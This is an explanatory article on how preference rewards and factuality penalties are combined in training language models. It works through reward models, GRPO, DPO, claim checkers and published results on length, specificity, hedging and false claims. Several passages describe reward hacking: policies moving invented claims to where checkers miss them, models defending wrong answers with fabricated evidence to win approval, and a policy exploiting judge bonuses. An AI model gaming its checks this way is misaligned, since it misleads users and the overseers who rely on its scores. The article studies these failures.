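# When preference reward models favor confident detail and factuality penalties punish it

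## Preference rewards, factuality penalties and how they are merged

Late in a language model's training, developers score its answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For long answers to factual questions, some developers use two scores. A preference reward estimates how good the whole answer would seem to someone comparing it with another. A factuality penalty lowers the score when an automatic checker finds statements that its evidence does not support. The merged reward is the sum of the two, and training pushes the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for choosing answers) to increase it. The two scores can disagree because readers tend to like exact dates, long lists of achievements and an unhedged tone, which are also where language models make things up.

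Suppose a user asks for a biography of Ilse Varga, an imaginary botanical illustrator mentioned on only a handful of web pages. One answer says in two sentences that Varga was a Hungarian botanical illustrator who worked for a Budapest museum in the 1920s and drew mostly grasses, and that her dates are uncertain. It makes four claims, all true, and one hedge. The other answer fills three paragraphs with details such as a birthday (14 March 1891), a teacher, two book titles and a medal won in 1934. It makes 20 claims, of which 12 are true and eight, including the birthday and the medal, are invented. A reader who has never heard of Varga will probably prefer the long answer, but a checker with a search engine will find a higher share of supported claims in the short one.

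If anything, these numbers make the model look better than it is. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 183 requests for biographies. It produced about ten supported claims per answer, and only 26% of its claims were supported.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A preference reward model learns from people's choices between answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking. The model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. The usual link between those numbers and the labelers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues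 (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). If the long Varga biography scores 2.5 and the short one 1.0, the formula predicts that 82% of raters would choose the long one. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons, where σ is the logistic function that turns a gap into a probability.

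The zero point of such a reward is therefore arbitrary. The InstructGPT developers shifted theirs so that the demonstration answers written by labelers averaged zero. More important for factuality, the loss has no term for truth. A false birthday lowers r only if labelers noticed false birthdays often enough to reject answers over them, and a labeler who cannot check a birthday has little reason to reject an answer because of it. InstructGPT's labelers were told to consider truthfulness, but helpfulness took priority while they were producing training data. They also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the training signal is itself noisy.

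Some developers replace the trained reward model with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Chen and colleagues had the judge first write its own answer, then compare the policy's answer with a reference answer and name the better one. This comparison gives a reward of 1 or 0.

### Training a policy against the reward

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, scores them and makes the high scorers more probable. To stop the policy from wandering off into text that the reward model has never seen, the standard objective charges for distance from the starting model:

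maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5 and the Varga gap of 1.5, a model that began by writing the two biographies equally often would end up writing the long one about 20 times as often as the short one. The KL term therefore limits how far a mistaken preference shifts the policy, but the policy still shifts toward the wrongly preferred answer.

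Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in that work). It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Any part of the reward that is equal across the group cancels out. If every sampled biography of Varga has the same factual precision, which ones training reinforces depends only on the preference reward, and the division makes even a small difference in that reward count as much as a large one. Chen and colleagues use a variant that omits the division.

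Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the policy's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The pairs need not come from human preferences. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, ran a factuality checker on each, and paired the answers with the widest gap in precision. They also required the two answers' lengths to be within 10% of each other, because the more factual answer tended to be shorter and DPO would otherwise have trained the policy to write shorter answers. Developers using DPO therefore weigh preference against factuality when they choose the pairs, before training begins.

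### How a factuality checker scores an answer

The usual checker works in four steps. It breaks the answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each, asks a language model whether the evidence supports the claim, and then computes

factual precision = supported claims / extracted claims.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *FActScore* with the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]". FActScore splits each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. Every fact counts equally, and the average excludes answers in which the model declines to respond. Human annotators found 26 to 41 facts per answer, and their work cost about four dollars an answer, so the paper also built an automatic version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole model but were less reliable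 on single claims. This matters for a training reward because it has to score one answer at a time, so errors are less likely to cancel out.

Biographies suit this procedure unusually well because nearly every sentence states a fact. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed *VERISCORE* for more varied writing. It extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It uses the surrounding sentences to replace pronouns with names, such as "she" with "Ilse Varga", then checks each claim against up to ten Google results instead of Wikipedia. It also replaces plain precision with F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and a rough measure of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims that models make on that kind of prompt.

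That last change can reverse which answer scores higher. With K = 10, the short Varga biography has perfect precision but a recall of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57. The long one has a precision of 0.6 and full recall, for an F1 of 0.75. Training on precision therefore favours the short answer, while training on F1@K favours the long one, which contains eight invented claims.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people verify 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Grouping contradicted and inconclusive claims together may do little harm for a famous person. But for Varga, a true detail recorded only in a parish register is penalized as much as a made-up medal, so a policy trained with this penalty learns to state what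 the web can confirm, which excludes some true details. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 running the steps.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier that checks the whole answer against the retrieved documents instead of extracting claims. The verifier returns 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't. Varga's parish-register detail now passes, and so does any invented detail that the documents don't mention.

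### The merged reward

In its simplest form the merged reward is a weighted sum:

merged reward = a × preference reward + b × factuality score.

The table applies it to the two biographies, with a = 1 and precision as the factuality score.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Extracted claims | 4 | 20 |
| Supported claims (the detail level) | 4 | 12 |
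| Factual precision | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Merged reward, b = 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Merged reward, b = 5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The long answer scores 1.5 higher than the short one on preference but 0.4 lower on precision, so the short answer earns the higher combined reward only when the precision weight b exceeds 3.75. Below that weight, the policy learns to include the invented details despite the penalty.

Published weights vary a good deal. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) add a trained preference reward model to a factuality verifier and a check on whether the answer followed instructions, each with a weight of 1.0. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give their preference reward model a weight of 0.1, against factuality terms whose weights sum to 1, and add a length penalty. The factuality terms need no search during training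 because the team samples the starting model eight times per question beforehand, checks its claims against Wikipedia, and uses the results to build a checklist of facts and a small model that scores truthfulness. Chen and colleagues combine precision, a bonus for the number of supported claims, and the LLM judge's verdict. For their main model, they set the bonus to zero and weight the judge at 0.1.

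A score's influence on the merged reward depends on its weight multiplied by its typical spread among answers to the same prompt. A weight of 0.1 in one system is therefore hard to compare with a weight of 1.0 in another without knowing how much the scores vary. Precision lies between 0 and 1 and a judge's verdict is either 0 or 1, while a Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed range.

Small choices in the factuality score also matter. Chen and colleagues divide supported claims by extracted claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that this formula favours answers with more claims even when precision stays the same. For Varga, it changes scores of 1.00 and 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.57, which removes nearly half of the short answer's advantage.

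When Chen and colleagues trained a model on the checker alone, its precision averaged over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. With the judge's verdict added to the reward, precision was 68.1% and the win rate was 54.4%. One of their early experiments shows the problem with using only the checker. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then recited correct facts about immigration law. A checker counts each of those filler claims as a success. The preference reward is meant to penalize such filler, but it also brings in the judge's other preferences.

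### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting trouble from a merged reward runs as follows. Each step is an empirical claim and could fail.

1. Preference rewards pay for confident detail. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that annotators often prefer fluent or confident answers even when they are wrong, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that longer answers are over-represented among the ones labelers choose.

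2. Confident detail brings false claims with it. In the human annotations of Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of its biographies became rarer, and for every model tested the later parts of a biography were less accurate than the opening. Asking for more about an obscure person means asking for exactly those parts. The link is not automatic, though. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) found that ordinary preference training reduced factual errors on its question-answering task, and InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, where the facts are in the prompt.

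3. The factuality penalty reaches only some of the false claims. VeriScore leaves out whatever it takes for opinion, and any checker can overlook a claim or misjudge its evidence.

4. Training then shifts the false claims to where they cost nothing. Suppose the checker never extracts three of the eight inventions about Varga, say remarks on her reputation among colleagues. It sees 17 claims, 12 of them supported, for a precision of 0.71. A policy that drops the five false claims within the checker's reach scores a perfect 1.00 with three inventions still on the page, and the preference reward may hardly move. That is a real improvement on eight. But the reward now registers no errors at all, and if raters like colourful remarks about reputation, the next gain comes from adding more of them.

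This can happen even if the policy has no representation of the checker, because GRPO and related methods reinforce whichever sampled answer scored higher. Some evidence suggests that training can exploit gaps in what a score measures. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or selective evidence. Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with Chen and colleagues' reward, 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request.

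Neither result shows the whole four-step sequence in one system, and the last step happens only if the checker's gaps are predictable from the text. If the checker skipped claims at random, the penalty would be weaker, but no kind of invention would be safer than any other. A policy can learn to invent remarks about reputation, for example, if the checker regularly skips them.

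## Testing what a preference model pays for length, specifics and confident tone

Preference reward models are said to favor confident detail, which combines three features of an answer: its length, how many specific facts it gives, and whether it marks any of them as uncertain. The long Varga biography is also more specific and less hedged than the short one, so we can't tell from its higher score which feature the reward model responded to. A developer needs to know that before trying to fix anything. If the reward model gives higher scores for dates, a length penalty may just produce shorter biographies that keep the invented dates.

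### Changing one feature at a time

A matched-edit test measures the effects of length, specifics and confident tone separately. The tester changes one of these in an answer, scores both versions with the same reward model and records the difference. Since the rest of the answer stays the same, the difference comes from the edit.

The table shows six edits, each made separately to this base answer: "Ilse Varga was a Hungarian botanical illustrator who worked for a Vienna museum in the 1920s. She probably drew mostly grasses." In this hypothetical example, Varga worked for a museum in Budapest, which she joined in 1924, so the base answer contains one error (Vienna) and one hedge (probably). All the scores are invented.

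| Edit | What changes | Invented score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base answer) | | 1.00 | |
| Add a true detail | "She joined the museum in 1924." | 1.40 | +0.40 |
| Add a false detail | "She joined the museum in 1921." | 1.38 | +0.38 |
| Lengthen without adding facts | "As an illustrator, she illustrated plants." | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| Remove the hedge | "probably" disappears | 1.30 | +0.30 |
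| Add a certainty phrase | "certainly" replaces "probably" | 1.15 | +0.15 |
| Correct the error | "Budapest" replaces "Vienna" | 1.02 | +0.02 |

The padding sentence and the sentence with the true date both add six words, but the padding raises the score by 0.10 and the date by 0.40, so about 0.30 of the date's gain comes from being specific. The false date raises the score by 0.38, almost as much as the true one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gain predicts that 59% of raters would choose the version with the false date over the version with no date. Deleting "probably" raises the score by 0.30, while replacing it with "certainly" raises it by only half as much, so this imaginary reward model penalizes doubt but doesn't reward emphasis. Correcting the city, in the last row, makes almost no difference. This is plausible, since one LLM judge, discussed below, gave only 0.1 point for a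 corrected error.

A single answer is weak evidence, so a tester repeats the edits over many prompts and reports each edit's average change in score, along with the share of prompts on which the score rose. Published tests mostly give the share. For a merged reward the average matters more, because it is the amount that the factuality penalty has to outweigh. Dividing the average by the typical spread of the preference reward among the policy's own answers to one prompt shows how much the edit is likely to affect training. A false date that raises the score by 0.38 has a large effect if those answers usually differ by 0.5, and hardly any if they differ by 5.

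Famous and obscure subjects need separate tests. A reward model usually has no search engine, so it can penalize a false date only if its training enables it to detect the error. It might penalize a wrong birth year for Marie Curie but still reward any plausible year for Varga.

LLM judges often give two similar answers the same score. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find the best answer in a set, and counted a tie with a worse answer as a failure. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6 when it saw the answers together but 53.1 when it graded each one separately. A small edit can therefore leave the score unchanged under separate grading. Showing the judge both versions together, in both orders, reveals smaller preferences. But if training uses separate grades, the tie is the correct result, because the policy will receive the same reward for both versions.

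### Why a correlation is not enough

Plotting reward against length for a few thousand existing answers, without editing them, can be misleading. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain the problem with this kind of comparison in *RATE*. Suppose a tester wants to know how a reward model responds to negative sentiment, and the negative texts in the dataset happen to contain more typos. Their average reward will then be lower even if the reward model ignores sentiment completely.

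Length has the same problem. Imagine a reward model that adds 0.3 for every specific fact and nothing for words. Facts take words to state, so longer answers will tend to score higher, and length may correlate with reward almost perfectly. Padding still earns nothing. The quantity worth measuring is what statisticians call an average treatment effect:

effect of a feature = average of [r(answer with the feature) − r(same answer without it)].

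The simple comparison subtracts the average reward of answers without the feature from the average reward of answers with it. This difference generally measures the feature's effect only if the two groups are alike in everything else the reward model responds to.

Editing by hand is slow, and a language model that makes the edits will change other things as well. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos while rewriting a text for some other purpose. A tester who compared the rewrite with the original would wrongly attribute the effect of better spelling to the edited feature. They therefore rewrite twice. To measure the effect of a hedge, they have the language model remove it, then add a hedge back to its own rewrite, and they compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so its effect cancels out.

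The cancellation assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions of the rewrite and that their value adds to the value of the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A language model told to lengthen an answer is likely to add specifics, and one told to shorten it is likely to cut them, so the two rewrites differ in detail as well as length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method, and its sample edit for length changes length, specifics and hedging together. The short version states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. It also weakens the claim by saying that people "may" experience the benefits. Short fixed sentences like the ones about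 Varga's museum avoid this problem but sound a little mechanical.

Adding a feature can also have a different effect from removing it, and Reber and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which effect to measure. A fifth fact about Varga may raise the score far more than a twenty-first. Someone worried that training will fill sparse answers with invented details should test the effect of adding details to sparse answers.

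### How much of the reward is for length

The most detailed evidence on length, and some of the oldest, comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack contains preferences inferred from upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

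| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

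The correlations are calculated within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot produce them. They could still reflect the extra facts in longer answers. To measure how much of the policies' reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but it rose by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from writing more. On Stack about half of the gain remained, though the starting model's answers there had little room to grow before reaching the length limit.

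The team then discarded the learned reward and trained on length alone, using a score that was highest at a chosen target length. A panel of simulated judges favored the results about as much as those of ordinary preference training. However, a preference for longer answers may not fully explain what the judges and the reward model favored. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than the starting model. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%.

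So extra words alone did not win comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL term, which keeps the policy near the starting model, ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptively. If they are right, rewarding length increased content, and a policy that lacks the facts might invent that content.

The labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models trained on them favored length strongly. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and the pairs on which they became confident tended to be those where the label favored the longer answer. Their confident errors came mostly from favoring the longer answer.

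Newer models seem to favor length less strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a widely used open collection of preferences, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They report that the models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a version reformatted as a list. With 100 prompts, a 60% rate for any single model has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The result is weak evidence that the models favor length, and because the edits could also add specifics and hedges, it doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

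### Specific details, true and false

Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence against a general preference for specifics in reward models. For each of 100 questions about research on language processing, they compared an answer that made a few specific claims with one that made many general ones. The reward models picked the vague answer much more often than people did, and they disagreed with the majority of three human raters on more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges showed the same tendency.

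In their example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and thereby lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one states that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer covers more ground, so a reward model that rewards breadth would choose it. The result is evidence against the idea that reward models always prefer specifics. It doesn't show what happens when someone adds a date or a medal to an otherwise unchanged answer, which is how the inventions in the long Varga biography work.

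The two rewards may also fail together in a different way. Almost any source will back the claim that exercise supports health, so a factuality checker will count it as correct. If the preference reward also scores such claims highly, the merged reward favours broad, true and nearly useless claims, and neither score pushes the policy back toward a useful answer.

Technical language is closer to the confident detail of the long biography, and the reward models did favour it more than people did. When only one of two answers in the Skywork data contained jargon, labelers chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models trained on that data favoured the jargon-heavy edits strongly enough to disagree with human raters on more than half of the pairs. Across the five features studied (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was +0.36 with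 the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

Some evidence does suggest that reward models favor specifics. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) tried to infer what a reward model rewards from the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Their method, Obj-Disco, shows a language model answers that the policy wrote at successive stages of training and asks it to describe what changed. LLM judges then score the answers for each proposed quality, and the program keeps the quality that best explains the part of the reward still unaccounted for. Repeating this process produces a short weighted list. For a helpfulness reward model built on GPT-2, one representative run gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice and 0.27 to length and verbosity. It also gave 0.08 to an unintended quality, being more permissive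 about illegal or unethical acts.

Those weights are weaker evidence than a matched edit would be. Specificity and clarity share one entry, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the list depends on the method. A simpler procedure applied to the same reward model gave a weight of 0.59 to factual accuracy and informative detail. Policies trained on lists from Obj-Disco reached over 90% of the reward that the original reward model produced, but several different lists could do that. The recovered qualities also change with the task. For summaries, the method found that training rewarded conciseness, so a developer who wants to know what a reward model favors in biographies has to test it on biographies.

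Huang and colleagues tested the effect of false detail in a large version of the 1924 and 1921 comparison. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to 100 prompts, then inserted false statements into one copy of each answer and similar true statements at the same places in another. They added about one statement per 1,000 tokens, so the density of errors did not fall as answers got longer.

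The team ran this test on one trained reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, and on GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o chose the true copy less reliably as the answers grew longer, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. Length affected the Skywork model less, but that model detected errors near the end more often than errors near the beginning. This partly helps with biographies, since Min and colleagues found that the later parts contain a larger share of unsupported claims. But the false birthday usually appears in the first sentence. A matched-edit test should therefore place the same false detail at several points in the answer.

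A reward model can score perfectly on this test and still reward a policy for inventing details, because the test never compares a false statement with no statement. Suppose a true date adds 0.40 to the score and a false one adds 0.20. The copy with the true date will always score higher, but a policy that can't supply the true date will still score higher by inventing one than by leaving it out. The table above includes a base row so that false statements can be compared with no statement.

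### Hedges and certainty phrases

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report the strongest numbers on tone in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score 183 pairs, built from 30 common phrasings. Each pair combined a question of the form "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average. Openings with a certainty phrase, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86. Replacing a hedge with a plain statement thus raised the average score by nearly six points, while adding a certainty phrase to a plain statement lowered it by more than three.

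The human data behind that reward model also show a bias against hedging, though a much weaker one. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with certainty phrases. They did not favour emphasis, choosing plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones.

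These counts are correlations, so they need the same caution as those for length. Raters may often reject hedged answers because the answers are wrong. When the same team prompted nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. This would not explain the reward model's own scores, however, because the openings it scored contained no answer that could be right or wrong.

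Readers also take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game with an imaginary assistant, showing them only the beginning of each answer. Players relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but when the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A policy can therefore sound confident just by leaving out "probably", and the reward model rewards it for doing so.

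Numerical confidence scores have a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They then made two copies of each answer, ending one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. Both models they tested, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, consistently preferred the copy with the higher score.

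High confidence in a good answer is reasonable, but the models also preferred high confidence in rejected answers. When Leng and colleagues attached a high score to the rejected answer and a low one to the chosen answer, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. The study compared high scores only with low ones, never with the same answer without a score, so its result doesn't contradict the penalty that Zhou and colleagues found for certainty phrases. The models may have rewarded a score of 9, penalized a score of 2, or done some of each.

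Tone also affects whether people notice factual errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides that language models wrote under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another marked factual errors. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

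Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The lower count from the researchers may partly reflect that the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. This was therefore not a matched edit, because the instruction changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since good answers may strike people as more assertive.

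The missed errors still matter for training, because a reward model can learn to penalize false claims only when raters catch them. In a separate part of the study, which used ordinary answers, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which they could spot without doing research.

### Testing a current reward model

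The latest of these studies on hedging and stated confidence date from 2024, while those on length and specifics run to 2025 and 2026. Zhou and colleagues tested a single reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates modern chatbots, and Leng and colleagues reported their main comparisons on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Bharadwaj and colleagues included stronger LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 but did not test hedges. A developer using a 2026 judge can reasonably guess that it penalizes hedging but should measure the penalty, ideally by hedging both a claim the policy is likely to get wrong and one it is likely to get right.

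A good benchmark score cannot replace that measurement. The best of more than 20 models on Long-form RewardBench scored 74.9. But outside the mathematics questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers were better, and the preferred answers were longer, averaging 1,463 tokens against 1,013 for the others in the question-answering part. Huang and colleagues argue that longer answers often contain more useful information, which may well be true. A reward model could still get many of its points by favouring length or detail, whether or not the details were correct.

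How soon a policy learns to exploit a bonus depends on more than the bonus's size. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added 0.5 to an LLM judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen quirk, then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total. On an instruction-following dataset, the policy began to exploit the bonus around step 116 when the quirk was using certain words, and around step 478 when it was self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words had been about as common in successful answers as in failed ones, whereas self-praise had been more common in failed ones. Across the six runs in which the policy exploited the bonus, it tended to do so sooner when the quirk was associated with good answers.

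Good answers are often detailed. If detail follows the same pattern, a policy will learn to add it early, while most of it is still true, and will keep earning reward for it after running out of facts it can state correctly.

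## Measuring what preference training alone does to false claims

A reward model that scores answers too highly for including dates and medals may still do no harm. The KL term might keep the policy close to its starting model, or the policy might produce enough true details to earn a high score. To find out, a developer has to train a policy on the preference reward and count the false claims in its answers.

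### Training one model three ways

The most informative comparison is between three copies of the same model, one trained on preference alone, one on factuality alone and one on both. All three need the same starting point because earlier training also affects how much a model invents. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. When shown five sample biographies to imitate, the raw pretrained model made 13.5 false claims per biography. After fine-tuning on answers written by people, it made 26.8. Anyone who compared a finished chatbot with the raw model would wrongly attribute this increase to preference training.

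True and false claims also need separate counts, since a policy can reduce its errors just by making fewer claims. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which trained a policy to make fewer false claims, checked for this and found 63.6 claims per answer before training and 63.4 after. Even a count of true claims can include filler, because it treats central and peripheral facts alike, as *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out.

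### Results for Llama-2 70B

Lin and colleagues trained their three copies with DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model. To make preference pairs, that model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts and graded them from 1 to 5. The best and worst answers to a prompt formed a pair, which gave 18,454 pairs. The grading instructions cover relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none of the five points is for accuracy. The experiment therefore tests the preferences of an LLM judge, and people might have chosen differently.

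To build the factuality pairs, the team used a checker to compare each claim with Wikipedia passages, then paired the answers with the highest and lowest precision. It used only prompts that called for facts and dropped any pair whose preference grades differed by more than 0.5, which left 3,315 pairs. Dropping those pairs makes joint training easier, because the remaining ones rarely train the policy against an answer that the judge strongly prefers.

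The table shows averages per answer on three test sets: 183 biographies, 241 factual prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark (Alpaca Fact) and 141 knowledge questions from the FAVA collection. "False" means that FActScore found no support for the claim in Wikipedia. The lengths are probably in characters.

| | Starting model | Preference only | Factuality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: true / false claims | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
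| Biographies: precision | 44.7% | 42.3% | 47.1% | 44.9% |
| Biographies: length | 1,221 | 1,494 | 1,166 | 1,395 |
| Alpaca Fact: true / false claims | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 23.1 / 28.7 |
| Alpaca Fact: precision | 38.6% | 41.6% | 48.2% | 45.0% |
| Alpaca Fact: length | 969 | 1,586 | 1,192 | 1,528 |
| FAVA: true / false claims | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 27.1 / 23.3 |
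| FAVA: precision | 54.4% | 52.9% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| FAVA: length | 912 | 1,540 | 1,104 | 1,422 |
| Win rate over the preference-only model | 27.1% | 50% (itself) | 40.8% | 51.7% |

Preference training added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to the average biography. One sample prompt asked for actors who started on Broadway. The starting model listed only names. The preference-only model gave most of them a debut year, a play and some awards, including three Tony Awards for Meryl Streep, who had won none. The jointly trained model credited her with three Academy Awards, which is correct.

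Factuality-only training reduced false claims on all three test sets. It also raised the win rate against the preference-only model from the starting model's 27.1% to 40.8%, though the judge still usually favored the preference-only model. On every test set, joint training produced more false claims than factuality-only training but fewer than preference-only training. Its 51.7% win rate is effectively a tie with the preference-only model, because the margin of error with 805 prompts is about 3.5 points. In biographies, adding the factuality pairs removed a little over half of the increase in false claims caused by preference-only training, but the joint model's biographies still contained 3.5 more false claims than the starting model's.

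The team repeated the experiment from a second starting point, a model fine-tuned on its own answers to factual prompts, which made only 19.5 false claims per biography. Preference-only training raised that to 28.7, a slightly larger increase than before. Joint training barely lowered the number of false claims, to 28.5, but added about two true ones. Preference training increased false claims from both starting points, while the factuality pairs reduced them mainly from the first.

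Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chatbot version of the model, fits the pattern. It beat the preference-only model 66.2% of the time and made 43.6 false claims per biography. But Meta used different data at every stage after pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences.

Some of the extra "false" claims may be true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared FActScore's labels with those of people who could search the whole web, and the two matched on only 70% of 786 claims. They differed mainly because FActScore checked claims only against the subject's own Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected a correct statement about who directed a film because the fact was on the film's page, not the actor's. A policy that adds obscure details will have true claims marked false more often than one that sticks to basics, so the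 true increase could be smaller than 8.2.

### More false claims can come with higher precision

On Alpaca Fact, preference training raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%, yet the average answer contained 5.6 more false claims. Precision rises whenever the added claims are more accurate than the ones already there. The average answer also gained 6.2 true claims, so 53% of the net addition was true. In the biographies, only 30% of the net addition was true, and precision fell.

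In the FAVA results, true claims rose by 6.9 and false ones by only 1.0, but precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. This is because FActScore calculates precision for each answer and then averages those scores, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. Pooling all the claims instead gives a rise in precision from 45% to 51%. A developer who reports only the average precision could therefore conclude that training made the model less accurate, even though most of the claims it added were true.

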